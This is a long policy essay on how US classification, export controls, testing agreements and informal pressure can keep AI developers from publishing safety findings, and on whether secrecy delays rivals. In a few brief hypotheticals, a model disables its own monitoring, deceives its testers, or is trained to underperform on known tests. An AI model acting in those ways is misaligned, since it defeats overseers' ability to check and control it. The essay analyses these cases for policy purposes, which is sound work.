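A company that does no work on nuclear weapons and files no patent applications can still lose the right to publish a finding. This usually happens after it has agreed to an arrangement such as a government test of its model, a defence contract, or a security clearance for one of its engineers. The general classification rules require the government to own or control the information. A company's own research normally doesn't meet that requirement, but any of these arrangements may cause it to.

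### The classification order in force

The classification rules are still those in Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), an August notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, still cites that order as their source, and President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security does not amend it. The ownership condition and the ban on classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment therefore still apply.

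According to the order's text in ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), a leak does not automatically end classification, so a cleared engineer could not confirm the reason for a pause even after a newspaper had printed it. Officials can also classify a document after someone asks for it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. They must consider each document separately, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must direct the decision or take part in it.

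Authorised holders can challenge a classification, and members of the public can request a review of whether something still needs to be secret. Both kinds of case can end at an interagency appeals panel, whose rulings only the President can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. A developer that wanted to explain a pause while people still cared about it could not rely on this process.

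### How a finding comes under government control

The clearest case is a result that government testers produce themselves. The June order, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), provides for such tests. It designates models that score above a classified threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" as "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning the score or the threshold.

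Suppose the company had run a similar test a month earlier. That result would still belong to the company, and the same number could be classified in the government's file and unclassified in the company's. Publishing it might be lawful. But an employee who had seen the government's figure would in effect confirm it by publishing, so a careful lawyer would probably leave the decision to colleagues who had not seen it.

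In a testing agreement, a company can promise not to publish something that the government could not have forbidden it to publish. The main federal testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In May 2026 the government signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Whether a developer may publish what the testers find depends on the terms of its agreement.

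Executive Order 14409 only hints at such terms. It describes a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, "subject to appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure requirements, among others. These requirements seem meant to protect the company's secrets from careless officials, but a developer that received classified feedback would have to accept duties of its own, and the detailed terms could add more.

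The Supreme Court has enforced promises of this kind against individuals. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Court made him give up his profits, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Snepp had held a position of trust inside an intelligence agency, so the ruling may not extend to an AI company that lent the government a model.

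A government contract can give the government ownership of a finding that the company produced as part of the paid work. A contract to adapt or test a model for military use could have this effect, but selling a finished product to an agency would not normally give the government a claim on the seller's separate safety research. If a model being adapted or tested under such a contract disabled its own monitoring on a classified network, the logs would belong to the government, even though the commercial version might have the same flaw. The company's best chance of publishing would be to reproduce the behaviour independently on the commercial version, but officials might still object that staff had known where to look because of their classified work.

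A security clearance comes with a nondisclosure agreement that may require the holder to get the government's approval before publishing on related subjects. In a company where only a few people have clearances, an executive without one might have to approve a pause recommended by an engineer who was not allowed to explain the reason. The NSA's proposed clearance rule for cryptography would put whole research teams under the same restriction as the engineer.

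### Which parts of the government's testing are classified

Executive Order 14409 classified the cyber benchmarks, but officials have withheld more than those from the public. About a week after Trump signed it, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The story, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The pause came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would still test models and share its results inside the government.

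The pause in publication lasted at least into November. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the President might bring more money to the centre, which had an annual budget of $10 million.

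An instruction to stop publishing applies to CAISI's staff. It doesn't classify their reports or restrict a developer that has tested its own model, but it removes one way for the public to check the developer's account. If a company stopped a release because of a dangerous capability, CAISI might have found the same capability or found that the company was exaggerating, and the public wouldn't learn of either result.

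At the start of August, the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order required. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but would remain unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An unnamed White House official told Axios that a document being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

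Some of the framework's contents reached the press anyway. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued to obtain the framework, collects the reports in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). They describe a 30-day review in which a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment, everyone who used it would be logged, and the company's own employees would have restricted access. Openly released models would be exempt. If the reports are right, government testers would be well placed to make any new discovery about a model during that month, and their results would belong to the government.

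### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit acted because it believed the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and who could use them, without legislation or outside oversight.

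The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. Marcus found little in it beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The nonprofit then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

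The October letter covered 30 records (60 pages), all of which the government withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter on a small AI news site, lists the grounds as national security (Exemption 1 of FOIA), secrecy under another statute (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4), and internal deliberation and legal advice (Exemption 5). The statute cited for Exemption 3 was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government.

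The largest group was 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could use a model before its release. The government said it had derived those names from confidential customer lists. It also withheld the record it cited on the scheme's legal authority, a draft executive order dated 24 May, so the public still could not read the legal argument for a process that companies were already going through.

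In August the White House described the framework as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the national security ground because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. The official who said this may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the document later, which the rules permit even after a FOIA request if a sufficiently senior official takes part. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret. The wording may only be careless, but a judge reviewing the decision would want to know which level the government meant.

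The emails raise a similar doubt. Officials may send classified information only to people with clearances and only over approved systems. Unless the emails to the AI companies met both conditions, either they were unclassified when sent or someone broke the rules.

| Material | Has the government classified it? | Why the public cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model | Yes | Executive Order 14409 makes the process classified |
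| Text of the voluntary framework | An official said no in August; the October letter implies yes | Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 |
| Messages naming trusted partners | The October letter implies yes | Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Draft order said to cover legal authority | The government did not claim so | Exemption 5 |
| CAISI's reports on AI models | No sign of it | Officials told the centre to stop publishing |

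The practical difference is who faces punishment. A government employee who leaked an unclassified CAISI report could lose their job, but would probably not be prosecuted under the Espionage Act unless the report contained closely held defence information. A company that had received the framework without signing anything could discuss it openly. No company has published it, perhaps because they accepted confidentiality terms or have to deal with the same officials when their next model is ready.

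A Semafor columnist thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding something important, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He saw the framework mainly as a way to give officials early notice of new cyber capabilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. That is a good reason to classify the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them, but a much weaker reason to hide the testing procedure. The columnist accepted that secret testing does not inspire confidence.

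### Export controls

Export rules can restrict a private finding even if the government has no claim to it. The State Department controls military items and the technical data about them, while the Commerce Department controls civilian items with military uses, including software and technical know-how. Under both sets of rules, showing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company with an unpublished finding in a controlled field might therefore need a licence before telling some of its own researchers.

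Publishing the same finding to the whole world may require no licence. The Commerce Department's rules generally exclude both information that is already public and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. But research loses the second exclusion if the researchers accept national-security restrictions on publishing it. A company that agreed to keep a cryptographic result private at the NSA's request could make that result harder to share lawfully with its foreign staff.

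The State Department has been stricter about military data. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its designs for a 3D-printed gun while officials decided whether posting them online was an unlicensed export.

Encryption was on the military list until the end of 1996. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and the trial judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a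 final answer, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The full appeals court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post most encryption source code online. Bernstein therefore won in practice but left no binding precedent, much as *The Progressive* did when the government dropped its case in 1979. A few months later the Sixth Circuit, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

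In 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the government's refusal to let the engineer Phil Karn export a disk of encryption code, although officials had let him export a textbook with the same code printed in it. A court that followed this ruling today might let the government stop an AI company from posting working attack software, but not from publishing a paper about the attack. If the court followed the Ninth Circuit panel instead, the government would need a licensing system with clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Neither approach would easily justify blocking a plain-language report that a model had deceived its testers.

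In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply and had never before applied this authority to model access. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), presumably because it could not sort users by nationality in that time.

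Anthropic could still discuss the order. The same day, it announced that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. It called the problem narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The public therefore learned roughly why the models had disappeared, but only from Anthropic, which wanted them restored.

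The restrictions lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended them, in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export". The wording suggests that the department counts letting a foreigner use a model as an export. If so, it could presumably also stop a company from showing a dangerous model to a foreign safety researcher, who might be the best person to check the company's reason for pausing.

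### Pressure on a company that refuses

Someone who wilfully breaks the Commerce Department's export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and Congress has exempted most decisions under those rules from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. After the June episode, a company that refused a request for secrecy would have to consider the real risk that a directive might follow, even one about a different product.

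The government also influences who may buy a new model early. Around the end of June 2026, OpenAI agreed to limit its upcoming models to partners that officials had vetted, although the government issued no public order. Without published criteria for choosing those partners, a company whose customers lost early access could not easily prove that the government was punishing it.

Contracts are another source of pressure. Earlier in 2026, according to Gizmodo, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September, although a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

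The First Amendment limits informal pressure as well as formal bans. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban anything.

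An AI company would have a good argument under that ruling if officials threatened it with an export directive unless it withheld a safety finding, but a much weaker one if they only asked and it agreed because it thought the request was sensible. The company would also have to be willing to sue the agencies that review its models, and to produce evidence of threats that officials probably made in private.

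### Comparable powers elsewhere

The United Kingdom's Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds officials, government contractors and people who receive leaked official information, so it would not normally cover a company's own discovery. The National Security Act 2023 can cover material that nobody has formally classified, but its main offence of disclosing protected information requires a purpose harmful to the country and a link to a foreign power. The European Union classifies documents held by its own institutions and leaves national security to its member states, whose laws differ. Germany, for example, defines a state secret by its content and the damage that disclosure would do, but its ordinary disclosure offence applies only if an official body has kept the information secret. China has the broadest powers. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology and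 binds companies and citizens as well as officials. Under separate rules from 2021, technology suppliers must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's supplier. These rules come closest to the compulsory "first look" that the NSA reportedly wants for cryptography.

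## Whether secrecy keeps a dangerous finding from others

Even if a developer and all its staff obey a secrecy rule, a foreign government can steal the finding, a rival can make the same discovery, and a careful observer can infer part of it by noticing that someone is hiding something. The case for classification depends on secrecy keeping the finding from others long enough to matter, despite all these risks.

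### What secrecy orders kept out of print

The best measurements come from patents. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office suppress applications that might harm the national defence. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. In cryptography, it issued them on 45% of the applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents. The office lifted most of the remaining orders together on 30 November 1945.

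Gross (2022), an economist at Duke University, used that sudden end to study the orders' effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. He identified about three-quarters of the secret applications from archives. To see whether their contents had leaked, he took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret applications. He counted how often each stem appeared in the text of non-secret patents each year from 1935 to 1955. If the secret ideas had leaked, their vocabulary should have spread before the orders ended.

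Until 1945, word stems from secret patent applications were no more common than other stems, and then their use jumped and stayed high. Gross found the same pattern in Google's scanned books. In those books, stems from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump, so the end of the war alone does not explain it.

These data are good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of public view, but they don't show that the orders kept them from the enemy. A spy who copied a secret application would leave no trace in published books. Independent discovery is also hard to detect, because an American who made the same invention and applied for a patent would probably have received a secrecy order too.

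The orders also had drawbacks. Gross estimated that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all been made secret was 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field after the war than a similar firm with almost none made secret. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts. Almost none of the new chemical terms from the chemical company Du Pont's secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about a tenth of the terms from its ordinary patents.

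Secrecy also held back later inventors. Because most orders ended together, applications filed in 1940 were usually secret for years and those filed in 1945 for only months. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, after Gross allowed for differences between fields and years. Most of the gap came from inventions filed three or four years after the secret ones. Inventors seem to have caught up eventually, but a round of improvements was missing.

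Peacetime orders had a similar effect. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Because nobody can cite a secret patent, they studied the older patents that each secret invention had built on. They matched these with other patents of the same technical class and year that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. The main comparison covered orders lasting at least three years, with 505 patents in the affected group and 1,244 in the matched group.

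While the orders were in force, the affected patents received about 1.35 fewer citations each, a fall of 41% relative to the whole-sample average. Five years after publication, the shortfall was 45%. A different statistical model gave smaller falls of 29% and 33%. Orders that lasted less than a year made no detectable difference, as one would expect, because patents at that time stayed unpublished for about two years anyway.

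The drop in citations probably means that some follow-on research never happened. Firms in sensitive fields might simply have stopped applying for patents, but citations from firms that did no research for the Defense Department fell more steeply than citations from its contractors, which had more reason to worry about secrecy orders.

The same result is indirect evidence that secrecy worked. If other inventors had quickly found the hidden ideas for themselves, work in those areas should not have slowed so much. However, de Rassenfosse and colleagues left foreign citations out of their count, so their figures measure how much secrecy held back Americans, not the countries the orders were aimed at.

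### Theft

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist authorized to work at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 despite the Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, was close to a copy. Classifying an AI company's findings would make leaking them a crime and add protections that most companies lack, such as isolated networks and background checks. These measures would be less effective against an employee who, like Fuchs, had authorized access.

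An AI developer also has to protect the model that made the discovery. Anthropic's July attacks were cheap to produce, so a thief who took the model could set it to work on the same problem without stealing the answer. Classifying a document would not prevent this. Anthropic and OpenAI seem aware of the problem, since they wrote in their joint statement that they had "tightened security around our most capable models".

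### Rivals who find the same thing

Rivals may reach a secret finding on their own, without stealing it. In October 2026 two companies separately settled a well-known question in theoretical computer science within about ten days. The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to *n* variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Under this hypothesis, a better method might lower *c*, but the time would always grow exponentially.

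*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) disproved the exponential time hypothesis by giving an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$. One of Anthropic's internal research models found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published the next day, describing the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Had Anthropic kept its result secret, OpenAI's announcement would still have made the refutation public ten days after the model's discovery.

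Outside experts then absorbed the idea very quickly. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. O'Donnell and Kintali had OpenAI's paper to work from, so this was not independent discovery. But their speed suggests that if a method leaks, defenders can't count on its difficulty to delay attackers for long.

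Nobody had a safety reason to hide OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis was also famous, and famous problems attract several teams at once. An obscure weakness in a little-used system might stay secret for longer because nobody else is looking for it, but widely used encryption gets more attention.

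Anthropic and OpenAI also made their cryptographic discoveries separately. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third company with a comparable model could probably find them too. If they found different ones, there may be many more, and a rival could do damage without rediscovering any the companies are hiding.

A government might already have been keeping a weakness secret when the companies found it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known for at least eleven years how to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. The agency's 2015 list of approved algorithms left these curves out, and its December 2026 guidance still accepts the algorithms on that list as a temporary measure. This is weak evidence, because an agency can prefer longer keys without knowing of an attack on shorter ones.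 If Wang is right, secrecy kept the attack from others for a decade, while finding it took rare expertise, and failed once AI models became good enough at mathematics to find it.

### Reading the silence

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause. Flyorov expected foreign physicists to respond. Early in 1942, while serving with the air force, he looked through American and British journals at the university library in Voronezh. He found no response and no new work on fission, and the leading nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start on one without delay.

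Western physicists had begun this silence voluntarily, and it included withholding a graphite measurement that might have helped the German programme. The silence therefore misled Germany but alerted the Soviet Union. It is hard to tell how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on a uranium bomb in 1941. Flyorov could also infer from the silence only that the subject was important, and he still had to rely on other people's spying and experiments for the details.

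Outsiders in 2026 had public clues to go on. The Information's report of 30 November on OpenAI's pause listed the kinds of mathematics that Mark Chen had told staff to avoid, including integer factorisation and discrete logarithms, on which RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography respectively rest. The NSA's warning and Matthew Prince's advice followed two days later. By 4 December, the cryptography blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) reported a consensus from "reading between the lines". Breaking P-256, the most common of the standard elliptic curves, is supposed to take about $2^{128}$ steps, and the consensus was that the true figure is probably much lower, though the blogger had no idea how much lower.

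Wang narrowed the search further by asking which algorithms the NSA still recommended and by citing a *Financial Times* report that the discovery did not affect RSA, which Prince had said might be at risk. On 5 December the mathematician Cook was already asking, in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026), how strong 256-bit curves would be if the rumours were true.

The companies have not confirmed any of this, and none of these writers had a method. But such a guess is useful to an attacker with a capable model, who can focus on one family of curves instead of searching all of cryptography.

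Defensive measures can also give a secret away. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reported that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain P-256 keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for the identity of websites. Google could hardly make the change quietly, since every site that depends on such a key has to replace it first, and foreign codebreakers can read the schedule too.

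### How far behind the rivals are

If rivals can repeat a discovery once their models are good enough, how long secrecy delays them depends largely on how far behind they are. The figure most often relevant here, that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, comes from the Reuters story that Geo News carried. It is weak evidence because an anonymous source attributed it to "some estimates" without naming them. The source was also describing how much time had been lost to the pause, and so may have had a reason to choose a low number.

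The figure also describes the models' general ability, and a country could be closer or further behind in cryptography. Such comparisons usually rely on models that outsiders can test, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries with unreleased ones. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the American lead, unless Chinese developers also have better models that they haven't released. A rival might also match the mathematics but lack the computing power to use it.

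If the 90-day figure is right, a Chinese developer would match Anthropic's October models in about January 2027. It would still have to aim its model at the right problem and check the answer, which can take weeks, though the public warnings have made the right problem easier to identify. The secret might therefore last anywhere from a few weeks to a year or more, and the evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

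### Whether defenders can use the time

Secrecy delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on what they would need besides the idea. A country that learned the design of an atomic bomb still had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years and large factories, whereas someone who learns how to break a cipher needs only enough computers. The delay also depends on how many people know the finding and how many other groups have a model they could use to make the same discovery.

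Some defenders are moving fast enough to benefit even from a short delay. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February 2027, according to BagheeraAltered. Cloudflare has moved up its target for completing the change from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems first. But a year of secrecy would end long before the federal agencies' deadlines.

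The delay also helps some uses of cryptography more than others. A forged signature is useful only while some system still accepts the old kind, so a bank that replaces its signatures before the method spreads has removed the danger. But an adversary may have recorded encrypted messages years ago, and it can read them whenever it obtains the method, whatever defenders do in 2027.

Defenders can use the time gained through secrecy only if they know enough to act. Under wartime patent secrecy, firms with government research contracts could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. Those firms differed from the others in many ways, so the permission may not be the reason, but the finding suggests that secrecy does less damage when the people who need the information can get it.

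A good secrecy rule would also lift secrecy once a rival had the finding, because secrecy would then mainly keep defenders from learning it. Wartime officials could lift an order if the enemy had comparable technology. But all four reviewing agencies had to agree, which took two to six months, and one official wrote that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave the order in place. A rival might be 90 days behind, so a review that slow could leave an order in force after it had stopped being useful.

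Secrecy may not help, even temporarily, when the evidence shows that a model deceives its testers. Other companies that train similar models by similar methods may produce the same behaviour without trying to, whether or not anyone steals the evidence. The first company's logs would help them recognise it. If the logs were classified, the other companies would have to discover the behaviour themselves, possibly after releasing their models.

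## What a pause tells the public when its reason is secret

While a finding stays secret, people outside the company may have only the pause itself to help them decide how worried to be. A pause can be evidence of danger, because stopping work is expensive and a company that saw no danger would rarely do it.

### Why a pause can count as evidence

A company that only says its work is dangerous gives outsiders little reason to believe it. The claim is easy to make, and the company may gain from being believed, for example by attracting investors who want a share of something so powerful. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, people cannot credibly reveal private information when others know they have a motive to misrepresent it.

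Even when the reason for a pause is secret, the pause can be a costly signal, an action that a developer with nothing to report would be unlikely to take because it would lose too much. A developer that pauses loses time, revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. But if a training run was already going badly, the developer loses almost nothing by ending it and calling the decision a precaution. Holding back a finished model that customers are waiting for is much better evidence of danger.

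*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. It describes a credible signal as a commitment that the sender would lose political standing, reputation or money by abandoning. One example is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. CSET calls the cost of such a delay an "installment cost", which the company cannot offset later. A research pause also costs the company more each week it lasts.

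CSET warns that costly signals create tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and that they can confuse some audiences. A secret pause is an extreme case because the company makes the full sacrifice but the public cannot see it.

Even an announced pause may be hard to verify. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how difficult it would be to send a signal without performing the action behind it. Customers notice when a product fails to appear, but they cannot see whether a research team has stopped working on a branch of mathematics. The paper also raises the question of how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning over time. If investors or regulators came to reward pauses, some companies would probably pause for show, and later pauses would be weaker evidence.

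### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose outsiders initially see a 5% chance that a line of research is severely dangerous. A developer pauses with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not, perhaps by mistake or for commercial reasons.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases of a possible danger, the danger is real in 50, and developers pause in 40 of those. They also pause in 95 of the 950 cases where the danger is not real. Since 40 of the 135 pauses involve a real danger, an unexplained pause should raise an outsider's belief that the danger is real from 5% to about 30%.

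The same result comes from multiplying the initial odds by the ratio of the two pause probabilities:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.8}{0.1}=\frac{8}{19},\qquad \frac{8}{8+19}\approx 30\%$$

Next, suppose that officials who have seen the secret reason vouch for the pause with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. Alternatively, the developer could publish evidence that outsiders can check. Such evidence would be hard to produce without a real danger, so suppose that only 0.005 of harmless cases, instead of 0.1, lead to a pause with evidence that passes the check.

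| What outsiders see | Real dangers, out of 50 | Harmless cases, out of 950 | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information either way | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| An unexplained pause | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| A pause that officials vouch for | 36 | 28.5 | 56% |
| A pause with checkable evidence | 40 | 4.75 | 89% |

In this example, an unexplained pause raises the probability of danger sixfold, but that probability is still below 50%. Evidence the public can check is more informative because it rules out most of the harmless cases.

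The 56% figure depends heavily on trust in the officials. The next table changes only the chance that they would vouch for a pause when the danger was not real.

| Chance that officials vouch for a harmless pause | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.045 | 89% |

If officials would vouch for any pause, their assurance is no evidence of danger, and the public's belief stays at 30%. To be as convincing as checkable evidence, they would have to vouch for fewer than one in 20 harmless pauses. Readers will disagree about which row applies, because they will disagree about how often officials would vouch for a harmless pause. Someone who remembers that the NSA secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys might choose 0.6, while someone who sees the agency as a careful technical authority might choose 0.1. After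 the same announcement, the first would put the probability of danger at 39% and the second at 79%.

The calculation also assumes that officials make their own judgement. If they only repeat what the company told them, their support adds little. If they asked for the pause, the company's decision to stop is weaker evidence too. Suppose a company that depends on an agency's goodwill would comply with a request with probability 0.9 if it saw a danger and 0.6 if it did not. Its compliance alone would raise belief in a danger from 5% to only about 7%, and outsiders would learn more from knowing that the agency had asked.

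This affects how much to infer from the reports that three companies paused in 2026. If three developers had paused independently, each with the probabilities in the first example, belief would reach 96%. But they reportedly paused at the request of the same agency, so the three pauses may be little stronger evidence than one.

A hidden pause can mislead people in the other direction. In the example, someone who expects to hear about pauses, and hears of none, should lower their belief from 5% to about 1%. From outside, a secret pause looks the same as no pause, so until the end of November 2026 the lack of news could falsely reassure anyone who was counting on the companies to stop if they found something serious.

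### Pauses that only governments can see

Some political scientists have argued that secret actions can still send credible messages if the right people notice them. Carson and Yarhi-Milo write in *Covert Communication*, a 2017 article, that most earlier research had treated secrecy as uninformative. They point to episodes such as President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which suggest that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and coerce adversaries. Their case studies come from the Cold War. Hanni explains in *Intelligence and strategic communication* that the audience for such a signal can be an ally or a rival.

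Carson's later book *Secret Wars* examines why even enemies sometimes decline to acknowledge a covert intervention that both sides know about. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and international security, his answer is that they fear escalation. A government hides the intervention from hawkish members of its own public, who might demand escalation, while other governments can still see it and draw conclusions.

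A similar argument supports keeping an AI pause quiet. If an American pause in codebreaking research became public, politicians might demand that it end before China caught up. A government that told only its allies could avoid those demands while it worked out what to do.

The secret pause of 2026 did not depend on public opinion. The companies had taken their findings to the NSA, which has the expertise to check them, and VandeHei reports that their progress "spooked" the agency. The government could act on evidence it could check while the public had not heard of a pause. So a developer under secrecy rules can still persuade the people with the most power to help.

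Persuading a rival government is harder, because a pause leaves little to observe. Soldiers on the other side can report the craters from a bombing campaign, but the only visible sign of a pause is an absence of results, which is also what a secret programme would produce. Flyorov inferred a secret programme from the wartime silence on fission. A Chinese analyst who noticed that American companies had stopped publishing codebreaking results might draw the same conclusion, especially after reading that the NSA was willing to let a small, dedicated team continue.

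### Rumours, warnings and reassurance

In late 2026 the public had to interpret several signals at once. The first concerned a finding that Anthropic was about to publish, a lattice attack on two post-quantum standards. The company privately showed the attack to several cryptographers in November. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A website then appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing eminent cryptographers and promising a statement.

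*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how eminent cryptographers set up an incident group to give measured advice, and people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. They had some reason to think so, because such cryptographers don't usually set up an incident group over nothing. There was a finding, but it was less serious than people assumed.

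*The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the morning of 30 November, a rumour that AI had cracked RSA had reached local television, and people online were telling one another to fill water jugs and print their documents. Anthropic stayed silent until that evening, when it released its paper, which had nothing to do with RSA.

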